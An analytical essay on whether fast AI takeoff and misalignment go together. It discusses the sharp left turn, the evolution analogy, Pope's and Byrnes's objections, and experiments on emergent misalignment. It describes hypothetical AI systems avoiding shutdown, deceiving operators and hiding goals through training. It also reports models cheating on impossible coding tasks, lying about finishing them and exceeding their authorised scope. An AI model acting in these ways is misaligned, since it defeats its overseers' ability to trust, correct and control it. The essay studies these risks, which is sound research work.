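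Much of the dispute is about how much people can learn before the first critical try. Paul Christiano agrees that "you have to get alignment right on the first critical try", but complains that Yudkowsky slides from this to the claim that "you can't learn anything" beforehand, which Christiano rejects. Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion of *Irretrievability* answer that he was always asking whether people would learn enough. That is a question of degree, and takeoff speed could affect the answer.

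Yudkowsky thinks takeoff speed makes little difference. In the discussion of *The Problem*, he imagines a city raising a dragon that will eventually be strong enough to burn it down. The keepers must apply what they learn from the baby dragon to the adult without a trial, and he argues that this is equally true whether the dragon matures in a decade or a day. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI at Redwood Research, replies that a difference between two situations does not show that lessons from one will fail in the other. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He says critics have to identify which features of the new situation would break the safeguards, and he doubts that methods for preventing scheming would happen to fail just when AI becomes able to take over.

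### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Collier argues in her review that the book's "one shot" claim depends on takeoff speed. She thinks people will have more than one shot at alignment if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, and the book's supplement says it matters little whether AI surpasses people "quickly or slowly". Vaniver (2025), in a discussion of *More Was Possible*, notes that even Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, decides against rapid self-improvement because it has not solved its own alignment problem.

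*Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees that going slowly helps but denies that it gives people more than one chance. The essay compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that people have only one real chance to deflect it. Engineers can draw on what they learned from earlier spaceflight, but if this mission fails, everyone dies. Similarly, people might learn something from a weaker AI's attempted takeover, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

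Collier conceded in the comments that she had been wrong to say the book's case depends on an intelligence explosion. She still thinks it depends on a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable gains the ability to escape and take over during a single night's run. Without such a jump, Collier finds the case for doom plausible but not certain. A defender of the book replied that Sable's abilities come from three technical advances, about as many as separated one recent generation of models from the next.

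Another version of the asteroid example, from the discussion of *Irretrievability*, helps to separate how much time people have from whether they can test their solution before they need it. If people can send rockets to intercept the asteroid, they may manage two attempts, one or none before it arrives, depending on how fast they work. If they rely on a shield close to Earth, they cannot find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, however early they build it.

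AI alignment has elements of both. A faster takeoff lets developers try fewer repairs on weaker systems, but even a slow one does not let them fully test what a system will do when it is able to take over. Collier is therefore wrong that gradual progress gives people a second attempt at the critical step. But the supplement's "quickly or slowly" conclusion does not follow either, because a slower pace allows more practice on weaker systems, which can make the first attempt more likely to succeed.

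A slower takeoff may also delay the critical try. Collier points out that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, since success also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage if power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving. This is harder if one system can improve itself very quickly. But he expects that if development continues, groups of AI systems will eventually be able to take over by acting together, so people may still face a critical try.

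### How strongly misalignment depends on speed

An example from Yudkowsky can show when speed matters. He supposes that 24 things change between the systems people can safely observe and the first system that could kill them. Developers notice early signs of 12 of these changes and imagine six more in advance, but they first encounter the other six when it is too late.

This is the slow case, on the assumption that developers fully deal with every change they notice or imagine. (Yudkowsky doubts that even two-thirds of their solutions would work when it counts.) In the fast case, the assumption is that they have no time to act on the early signs, so they deal with only the six changes they imagined beforehand and eighteen are left. If each remaining change independently has a probability *b* of making the system misaligned, then with *n* changes left, P(M) is 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ. The last two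 columns use a P(F) of 0.3, as in worked example 1.

| *b* | P(M\|not F) | P(M\|F) | P(F,M) | P(F) × P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.297 |
| 5% | 0.265 | 0.603 | 0.181 | 0.110 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

If each change has a 50% chance of ruining alignment, takeoff speed hardly matters, because six changes already make misalignment almost certain. If the chance is 5%, a fast takeoff more than doubles the probability of misalignment, and assuming independence would understate P(F,M) by about 40%. If it is 0.1%, a fast takeoff triples the probability of misalignment but adds only about one percentage point.

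Yudkowsky's view is close to the top row. He doubts that two extra years would let Anthropic solve alignment, though he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he was not claiming any part of it would be impossible for people with a hundred years. In his view, the difference between a takeoff of months and one of a few years is too small to matter much.

Some of his critics think a few years could matter a great deal. One participant in the discussion of *The Problem* estimates that a three-year window with near-human AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely. This estimate covers failed response as well as misalignment, so only part of the reduction comes from the link from F to M.

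Others expect to need fewer cycles. Another participant gives about a 60% chance that, with moderate further work of the present kind, in the vast majority of contexts AI won't scheme until somewhat after it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* takes misalignment seriously but rejects the idea that people are doomed if transformative AI arrives soon. Even on these more hopeful views, a takeoff that left no time for repairs could be dangerous.

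The effect also depends on when alignment research is most useful. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the figure by about one percentage point. At that rate, shortening the dangerous period from 24 months to 2.4 would raise the risk by less than two percentage points. But McAleese also expects research to become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can then experiment on the kinds of system they need to align. If most of the useful lessons come from systems built shortly before superintelligence, a fast takeoff removes the most valuable part of the research, and the increase in risk could be many times larger.

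## The sharp left turn as a joint source of capability jumps and misalignment

Nate Soares expects that at some point a single change in how an AI system works will make it far more capable and also break its alignment. He calls this change the sharp left turn. If he is right, a fast takeoff (F) and misalignment (M) can have a common cause in how machine intelligence works. That would connect them more closely than if a fast takeoff led to misalignment only because developers ran out of time for repairs, in which case more time should reduce the risk.

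### Soares's argument

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, begins by predicting that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises well, meaning that it copes with situations unlike those in its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. Nobody would need to train it for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering.

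*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* points out that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, although evolution did not select for either. Soares argues that skill in such different fields comes from one source because many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as the same arithmetic works for apples and for money. He compares this general skill to a well that a system slides into once training has pushed it far enough.

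Soares describes an attractor well that pulls AI systems towards general capabilities but has a "free parameter", the goal a system uses its skill to pursue. The same skill in planning and chemistry would help an AI cure a disease or cause one. Nothing comparably strong pulls the AI's goals towards the ones its developers prefer.

Finally, Soares argues that greater skill tends to undo the alignment that earlier training produced. He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives described in English, let operators remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and give good answers to moral dilemmas. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking holds up, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. But once it reasons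 well enough to see that it could achieve very little if switched off, its training to accept shutdown fails, and it starts avoiding shutdown and deceives the operators where that helps.

Soares presents this as the default outcome. He considers alignment a normal scientific problem, about as hard as others that people have solved. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks almost nobody is working on the central part of it. A solution would have to keep a system aligned through the turn or make it aligned afterwards.

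### Why training might correct beliefs but not goals

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect an AI's skill to improve without a matching improvement in its goals. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions. Suppose a warehouse AI believes a shelf can hold a tonne when it can hold only half that. The shelf collapses, and training can use the error to improve both the belief and the way the AI forms beliefs.

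A wrong goal may produce no such error. Suppose the developers want the AI to keep customers satisfied, but it learns to pursue high ratings. As long as only satisfied customers give high ratings, both goals lead to the same behaviour and training has nothing to correct. The difference shows only when the AI finds another way to get high ratings, such as writing them itself. Yudkowsky adds that human judges cannot completely solve this problem. A system can win their approval by deceiving them, and because their mistakes are systematic, it may also learn to do what they mistakenly approve of.

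One objection is that each step of training can reward an AI both for being competent and for doing what people want, so the two should improve together. In a follow-up essay, Soares replies that this assumes all gains come from training. Much of what modern people can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. An AI might likewise build on its own discoveries, and its developers' corrections would then no longer shape each new ability.

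This asymmetry is a good reason to think that becoming more capable will not by itself repair a wrong goal, but it gives no reason to think that a system with the right goal will lose it. To support that second claim, Soares also needs training to produce only shallow alignment, meaning that the system has habits that match what people want in familiar situations but no underlying goal that does.

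### The analogy with human evolution

The main historical evidence for shallow alignment is a single case, human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. It gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a desire for fitness itself, and those drives served fitness well enough in the environment where they lived. When their descendants became able to understand genetic fitness, they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, and they invented contraception.

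*AGI Ruin* also uses human evolution to suggest when alignment might fail. Yudkowsky puts the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and notes that people were still reproducing much as selection had shaped them to. That changed later, when a burst of new technology altered many of the conditions on which the old drives depended. If AI follows the same pattern, developers could see good alignment for most of its rise, and then many safeguards could fail at about the same time.

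How badly evolution failed is debatable. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, summarises Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace's case that it failed less badly than is often claimed: humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may colonise the universe. On the other hand, birth rates in most countries are well below replacement, and Byrnes remarks that nobody is bidding their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

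Evolution may also be the wrong comparison. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model during training, is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Breeders can check their results and change course. Christiano has suggested that if the smartest friendly people ran such a breeding process carefully, it might keep working until far beyond present human abilities. Nobody checked the results of natural selection, so its failure is weaker evidence about developers who do check.

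### Three claims and their relation to speed

Soares's argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divide it into three:

1. An AI system's capabilities generalise to many domains without specific training for them.
2. Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during this transition.
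3. People cannot prevent the transition or align the system, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice but cannot make progress fast enough.

They treat two further claims as optional: that capabilities in different domains all generalise at the same time, and that they do so in a sudden jump. The hypothesis therefore does not strictly require a fast takeoff. A system could become general over several years while one alignment technique after another stopped working.

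Krakovna and her colleagues also suggest that a jump could happen when a system that has been steadily improving at many skills gains a missing skill that was holding the others back. For example, a good planner that forgets everything between tasks cannot build on its own work. If its developers give it a lasting memory, its knowledge can start to accumulate, and its existing abilities become much more useful. Alignment methods that seemed to work before the change may not work after it.

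A takeoff can also be fast without a sharp left turn. Suppose AI systems speed up research tenfold, but the models they build are larger, more efficient versions of the same kind, and the usual alignment methods still work on them. Capabilities would rise very quickly without breaking alignment. Soares says he is not talking about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps redesigning itself. Such self-improvement is one route to a sharp left turn, but humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

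### How much the hypothesis raises P(M|F)

If L stands for a sharp left turn, the probability of misalignment in a fast takeoff is

P(M|F) = P(L|F) × P(M|F,L) + P(not L|F) × P(M|F, not L)

P(M|F,L) is close to 1 almost by definition, because a sharp left turn includes the failure of existing alignment, and the system stays aligned only if someone repairs the alignment in time. A forecaster therefore mainly has to estimate P(L|F), the share of fast takeoffs that would involve a turn. If she thinks AI can quickly get far past human level only by becoming general in the way Soares describes, P(L|F) is high and P(M|F) is close to 1. If she expects most fast takeoffs to come from faster research on familiar kinds of systems, the hypothesis raises P(M|F) much less.

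The table shows what this means for a policy that slows takeoff. The numbers are illustrative, and slowing takeoff is assumed not to prevent the turn. Slowing a fast takeoff lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.6 to 0.3 without a turn, but only from 0.95 to 0.9 with one.

| P(L\|F) | P(M\|F) | P(M) if the same takeoffs are slowed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
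| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The more likely a turn is, the more dangerous a fast takeoff becomes and the less a slowdown helps.

Soares's follow-up essay explains why extra time with weaker systems might achieve little. He imagines someone who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and gets better and better at decoding their vision. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanning tools can no longer decode what it is thinking. Tools for reading an AI's thoughts might fail in the same way when those thoughts start to matter most. Soares also expects the turn to break the tie that current training methods create between capability and alignment, so the two would not keep improving together as some hope.

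Extra time could still help on this view. Soares thinks a technical understanding of how minds work could solve the problem, and developing one takes years. A slower turn might also let people study the new kind of system before it becomes too dangerous. But a government would mostly delay the failure if it only lengthened the period before the turn while researchers kept refining methods that work only on weaker systems.

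### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the human leap had a cause that does not apply to AI. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Evolution passes on only genes, which change very little in a generation. By Pope's rough count, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

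On this account, the human leap did not need a sudden improvement in the brain. Brains improved gradually, but most of the enormous amount each generation learned was lost until people could pass on enough of it for knowledge to accumulate through culture.

AI developers are not wasting anything similar. They already put human knowledge into each model through its training data, and they spend most of their computing power on training large models instead of searching over millions of small ones and deleting what each has learned. They usually train a new model from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing power than its predecessor that saving all the earlier work would speed up progress only modestly. Pope sees no untapped source of progress a billion times larger that some new method could suddenly make available.

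Pope makes a similar objection to the part of the analogy about goals. He argues that each person's brain learns afresh from the world around it, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than one system that was trained in the ancestral environment and went wrong in the modern one. To reproduce the failure seen in evolution, developers would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than their own training process, and leave it unsupervised.

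Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers should still worry about fuel tanks, but they can't learn from that company's record how likely their own cars are to explode.

He does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out new training data that gives them new abilities. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and to allow experiments along the way, and he expects most alignment techniques to keep working. He is more worried about AI that refines its own training data, since feedback loops could lead it away from human values. His argument therefore removes one reason to think that F and M would occur together.

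Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes Pope's history on the grounds that animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation, chemical signals and the microbes a mother gives her young. If so, the ability to pass on learning cannot by itself explain why only humans leapt ahead. Pope can answer that humans pass on far more, but then it is unclear how much is enough, or whether something else was also needed.

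### Byrnes's three ingredients

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks a leap is still possible. In his account, open-ended progress needs three ingredients:

- Generation: producing new ideas and passing them on.
- Selection: keeping the ideas that are true or useful and discarding the others.
- Open-ended accumulation: building further ideas on the ones that survive.

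Pope's argument concerns how quickly a system takes in and passes on ideas. Language models do this at a rate much closer to humans' than to other animals'. But Byrnes says that a system that keeps producing ideas may fill up with nonsense if it doesn't select among them, and has to start again each time if it doesn't accumulate them.

Mathematicians, who have the full set, can make progress without new data. A group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. For some kinds of problem, an AI can do something similar by using an external check on its work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn from many games of chess because the rules determine who wins, and an AI can use proof-checking software to find out whether a formal proof is correct. Law, military strategy and AI alignment have no such check. People make progress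 in these fields partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know.

Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models lacked the full set of ingredients. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a scientific community can leave it out of the next textbook. The models could make such corrections only within the text they were working on, or when developers trained them again. That assessment is old for this field, since task horizons have doubled about seven times since then at the pace Chan and colleagues estimate. Byrnes also allowed that unreleased models might already be developing the missing ingredients.

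His larger point does not depend on the date. Over the past 100,000 years, people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and without being given a better learning method. An AI with all three ingredients could likewise become far more capable without larger training runs and without redesigning itself. The gains would come from knowledge the AI builds up for itself, which answers Pope's argument that developers have no great reserve of computing power left to release.

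The same process could put alignment at risk. In place of evolution, Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them many drives, including an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, and checks that these lead to the right behaviour in the Africa of that time. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. Humans have changed their world so much that their drives often no longer serve her purpose. An AI that keeps inventing new options could also end up in conditions its developers never tested.

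Byrnes notes that developers can supervise an AI while it learns, whereas Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years. They may also be able to give the AI their intended goal explicitly, which Ev never did for humans. He leans towards pessimism because people may not be able to follow a system that keeps changing how it thinks, but he does not regard the outcome as settled. He also expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run, possibly taking a couple of years. His version therefore supports a strong link between F and M without making either certain.

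### The argument without evolution

*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's essay, describes how training alone might cause a sharp left turn, and this part of the case does not rely on history. Early in training, a neural network may be a loose collection of habits that together serve some goal fairly well. An agent that plans consistently towards a goal would score better, so training pushes the network in that direction. But the agent may store its goal quite differently from the way the habits did, and nothing in training specifically favours an agent that keeps the same goal. The system could therefore acquire a new goal through the same process that makes it more capable.

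This mechanism is plausible, but its effect might be small. If the new agent's goal makes it behave badly during training, training will penalise it. The dangerous cases are agents that behave well throughout training and differently later, and the review does not estimate how common they would be. The reviewer also says he has not worked on the problem and does not understand it well.

An aligned system might help preserve its own alignment through the turn. Krakovna and her colleagues have considered a plan in which developers first find a model that has good goals and understands its own situation. Such a model would have a reason to preserve its goals as it became more capable, and might refuse changes that threatened them. One critic objects that if the model's goals had always differed slightly from what people wanted, it could preserve them perfectly and still go wrong, because greater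 ability would make the difference matter more. The plan works if developers get the goals right beforehand, but the turn makes it hard to check whether they have.

Without the evolution analogy, there are still reasons to think that a turn could happen, but few grounds for saying how likely it is. That single historical case was much of the reason a turn seemed likely. Someone who accepts Pope's objection should lower P(L|F), though not to zero, because Byrnes's route to a leap does not depend on evolution having wasted what animals learned.

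### What would count as evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the matter. Soares anticipated something like this complaint in 2022. He said that most of the advance evidence he expected was already available, and conceded that sceptics might therefore stay sceptical until too late. He wrote that he could change his mind if he gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. But he could not specify those levels and only hoped to recognise them.

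Good behaviour from today's models does little to settle the question. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but Soares had predicted that alignment scores would improve before the turn. If his hypothesis and its rivals predict this improvement with about equal confidence, seeing it gives little reason to favour one over another.

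Byrnes's version is easier to test because he specifies what would have to change. Researchers could let a contained system learn for months, keeping what it discovers, in fields where its answers can't be checked externally. They could then test whether its abilities grow without further training by its developers, and whether it still accepts correction once it has new options. Simultaneous failure of several alignment techniques as its abilities spread into new fields would be strong evidence for a sharp left turn. A turn would look less likely if the techniques kept working in successive systems of this kind, including systems able to do original research unaided.

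Suppose a forecaster puts P(L|F) at 0.5 and thinks alignment would survive such an experiment with probability 0.2 if fast takeoffs involve a turn and 0.8 if they do not. One success should lower her P(L|F) to 0.2, which, with the figures in the table, lowers her P(M|F) from 0.78 to 0.67. Her estimates should change less if the system was too weak to gain anything by resisting correction, because then even someone who expects a turn would have expected the experiment to succeed.

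## Whether gradual progress and tractable alignment go together in deep learning

Optimists about AI often believe both that it will keep improving gradually and that developers will be able to align it. Developers build nearly all leading systems by deep learning, which makes a long series of small adjustments to a large neural network. If both beliefs follow from this way of training AI, a fast takeoff (F) and misalignment (M) still have a common cause, but it makes both unlikely. In the terms of worked example 2, the optimists think deep learning puts us in World B.

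They and Soares can still agree that the premises are correlated. For any two events,

P(F,M) − P(F) × P(M) = P(not F, not M) − P(not F) × P(not M)

If fast takeoff and misalignment coincide more often than they would by chance, then slow takeoff and alignment do too, by exactly the same amount. In worked example 2, each increase is about 0.088. A forecaster who takes Soares and the optimists equally seriously should therefore treat fast takeoff and misalignment as strongly dependent. If she were certain that the optimists were right, she would give both a low probability and have little dependence left to account for.

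Three features of deep learning might support both halves of the optimists' view:

- Small updates. Training measures the network's error on some examples and changes its parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Skills build up over many such updates, and developers can test the network along the way.
- Broad human data. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. It picks up their knowledge and their views about right and wrong from the same source, and it improves as developers add data and computing power.
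- Direct control. Developers choose what training rewards. They can also inspect and change every parameter, and can repeat an experiment from the same starting point.

Direct control is a reason to expect alignment to be tractable, but it is little evidence about the pace of progress, so the argument for a common cause depends mainly on the first two.

### Pope and Belrose on direct control

*AI Is Easy to Control*, an essay by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and relies heavily on the direct control developers have over AI systems. Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their comparison with raising children. Parents cannot see or edit what happens in a child's brain, so they use role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still turn out reasonably kind. AI developers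 can calculate which changes to a network would produce the behaviour they want. They can also test a model in many simulated situations and reset its memory each time, so it cannot adapt to the experimenters.

Pope and Belrose apply this to an AI that is secretly planning to kill its developers. The plan takes up parts of the network that could be doing something useful, so they expect gradient descent to rework those parts to improve performance. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies that an AI with a strange goal may realise that it has to score well in training to achieve that goal later. Training would then make it better at scoring well without changing the goal.

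Whether training removes a hidden goal depends largely on how much computation the goal uses. Training should reduce the computation a model wastes by plotting during every answer, but a model that thinks about its goal only when an opportunity appears wastes very little. Byrnes notes that a person can keep a secret desire for years, and think millions of thoughts in that time, without the brain overwriting it. He suspects that this is because brains learn by a cruder method than gradient descent, so the example may not apply to language models.

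Pope and Belrose also argue that human values must be fairly simple, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years, whereas science is so complex that it needs specialists. They expect an AI that learns morality before it becomes powerful to want to stay moral. The critic agrees that a capable AI will find human values easy to learn, but denies that learning them will make it care about them. Knowing what people want would also help a misaligned AI appear cooperative.

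Byrnes's own main objection is that the essay takes today's language models as its guide to future AI. If a future system kept learning as it worked, as people do, reading a newspaper would change it slightly, and yesterday's safety test would have examined a different system. Controlling its inputs would also achieve less, because it could arrive at a dangerous idea just by thinking. In the discussion of Byrnes's reply, Belrose denies that the argument needs future AI to resemble a language model. She thinks it applies to almost any system that developers align by white-box optimisation, which means directly working out changes to the system's internals. That may well be true of the argument about hidden plots, but experiments on a system that keeps learning would still not be repeatable.

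### Millidge on judging and acting

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that an AI's alignment should keep up with its abilities because it is easier to judge outcomes than to bring them about. He got the idea from a conjecture in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a policy model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy.

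Millidge gives several reasons to think they were right. Reward models often consist of a small component added to a large language model, and they work well even though developers put little effort into training them. A judge can deal with uncertainty by assuming that anything unfamiliar is bad, while an agent that has to get things done needs to explore. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Small children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

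Byrnes illustrates the same idea by noting that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People could therefore teach an AI preferences about actions that nobody yet knows how to take.

Millidge uses "alignment" to mean the ability to judge outcomes, whereas Soares is concerned with the goals a system acts on, so they could both be right. A model might be better than any person at recognising disastrous plans and still carry one out. RLHF is meant to bring a model's actions in line with good judgement by training the policy on a reward model's scores. But this also rewards the policy for finding answers that the reward model overrates.

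Suppose a reward model is right about 99.9% of possible plans but mistakenly gives top marks to the other 0.1%. An agent that picked a plan at random would rarely choose one of these, but an agent that compared 10,000 plans would find about ten, all near the top of its list. A reward model that generalises well on average can therefore still fail under strong optimisation. Millidge acknowledges this problem, especially where the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. He also says he does not fully understand how developers would instil values in an agent that acts partly from learned habits rather than explicit plans.

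*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* raises a different objection. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which helps abilities carry over to new situations because a simple rule that works on many problems is often correct. The essay argues that this tendency helps alignment much less. A simple goal can fit the training without being the intended one, as with the AI that learned to pursue high ratings.

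### How smooth progress has been

AI progress has been steady for more than two years on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a trend of about 15 points a year since April 2024, and its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

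Scores on a single benchmark can rise quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, 30.2% in late July and 62.7% in early September.

These rises are less abrupt than they look. When many tasks are of similar difficulty, scores stay near zero until models are almost good enough and then climb quickly. One way to allow for this is to treat each score as a success rate and convert it to odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose from 0.005 to 0.43 in about four months and then to 1.68 in about six weeks. They roughly tripled each month in both periods, with no sign of a sudden jump in between. This is weak evidence because there are only three scores, from different models, and one is close to zero, but it shows how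 steady improvement can produce a steep curve.

A system's performance on the same benchmark can also jump without further training. The 62.7% score came from a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% using a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working memory. Small updates to a network do not guarantee small changes in what people can do with it.

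The steady trend is also only limited evidence against a fast takeoff, because F does not require a jump. At ten times the present pace, the index would rise by about 12 points a month, but it could still rise one point at a time. Epoch estimates that progress became about 90% faster in April 2024, even though developers used deep learning both before and after. The size of each training update does not determine how many updates developers make in a month or how good their next training method will be. Deep learning may make progress continuous, but that alone does not make P(F) low.

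### How training generalises

Experiments since 2025 have tested how far the effects of training spread, with mixed results for optimists. Betley and colleagues gave a finished model further training, called fine-tuning, on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it did so in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

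This effect is called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate. Code that is harmful without any good reason suggests a malicious author, and the model then imitates that author in every context. Another is that some of the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

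*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model. The experimenters found a persona-related pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Suppressing this activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Removing the pattern from the training updates instead made almost no difference. These results seem to favour the first explanation.

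If so, the optimists are right that a model learns a general idea of good and bad character from human data. But because the idea is general, a small amount of bad training can change the model's behaviour broadly. The optimists can fairly reply that direct access to the network also let the experimenters prevent the damage, at least once they knew where to look.

Other attempts at prevention or repair have had less success. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. However, they could partly predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so developers might get some warning.

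*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an attempt to repair a model that fine-tuning had misaligned. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The experimenters then pushed the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty. The steered model scored higher than the original on an honesty test but still gave misaligned answers at least 20% of the time.

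These percentages depend on how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment occurs across model families and sizes, but that rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A high rate may also partly reflect a general loss of ability. Researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects.

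Researchers have also tried to make good behaviour generalise. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave. This took place after the main stage of training but before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour when models worked as agents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effect of a similar method faded as the tests became less like the training material. In realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI did about as well as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The documents may matter mainly when they change how a model interprets its later alignment training, but testing this would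 require a direct comparison.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that models will learn the intended lesson without help. Suppose a user always chooses the option that is both kinder and more formally worded. When a later choice is between a kind option and a formal one, a model has to infer which one the user cares about. The nine widely used models in the study tended to generalise the shallow preference, such as formality, and generalised the deeper value, such as kindness, less often than chance. Larger models were not reliably better. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped somewhat, but they still fell short of chance. The benchmark measures what models infer about preferences, not what they pursue, but the optimists expect models to infer values correctly with ease.

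Leading commercial models also misbehave when the task gives them a reason to. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing such a task in 29% of samples. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

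The 45% figure does not measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because a model given an impossible task can only admit failure or cheat. Cheating on a test also does not show that a model has a lasting goal its developers would reject. But developers have unusually good control of the training signal in coding, because they can check automatically whether a program passes its tests. A model can also learn from this signal that passing is what counts. Bowkis and colleagues observe that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks, which is a concern if developers plan to give future systems harder work.

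### Supervision and autonomy

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how closely people supervise a system while it learns. If people work with an AI at nearly every step, they can tell it what they think of each new option it discovers, and its alignment may generalise well for the reasons Millidge gives. If the AI learns by itself for a long time, like Ev's humans, its earlier good behaviour is a weaker guide to what it will do.

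Optimists might reply that people will stay involved. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks people are involved now mainly to supply skills that models lack, and developers are trying to build models with those skills. Optimists might also say that an AI's good motives will persist while it works alone, so an AI asked to design a protein would use its inventiveness on the protein rather than on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes thinks this is neither safe by default nor doomed, and wants to know more about how such an AI would learn.

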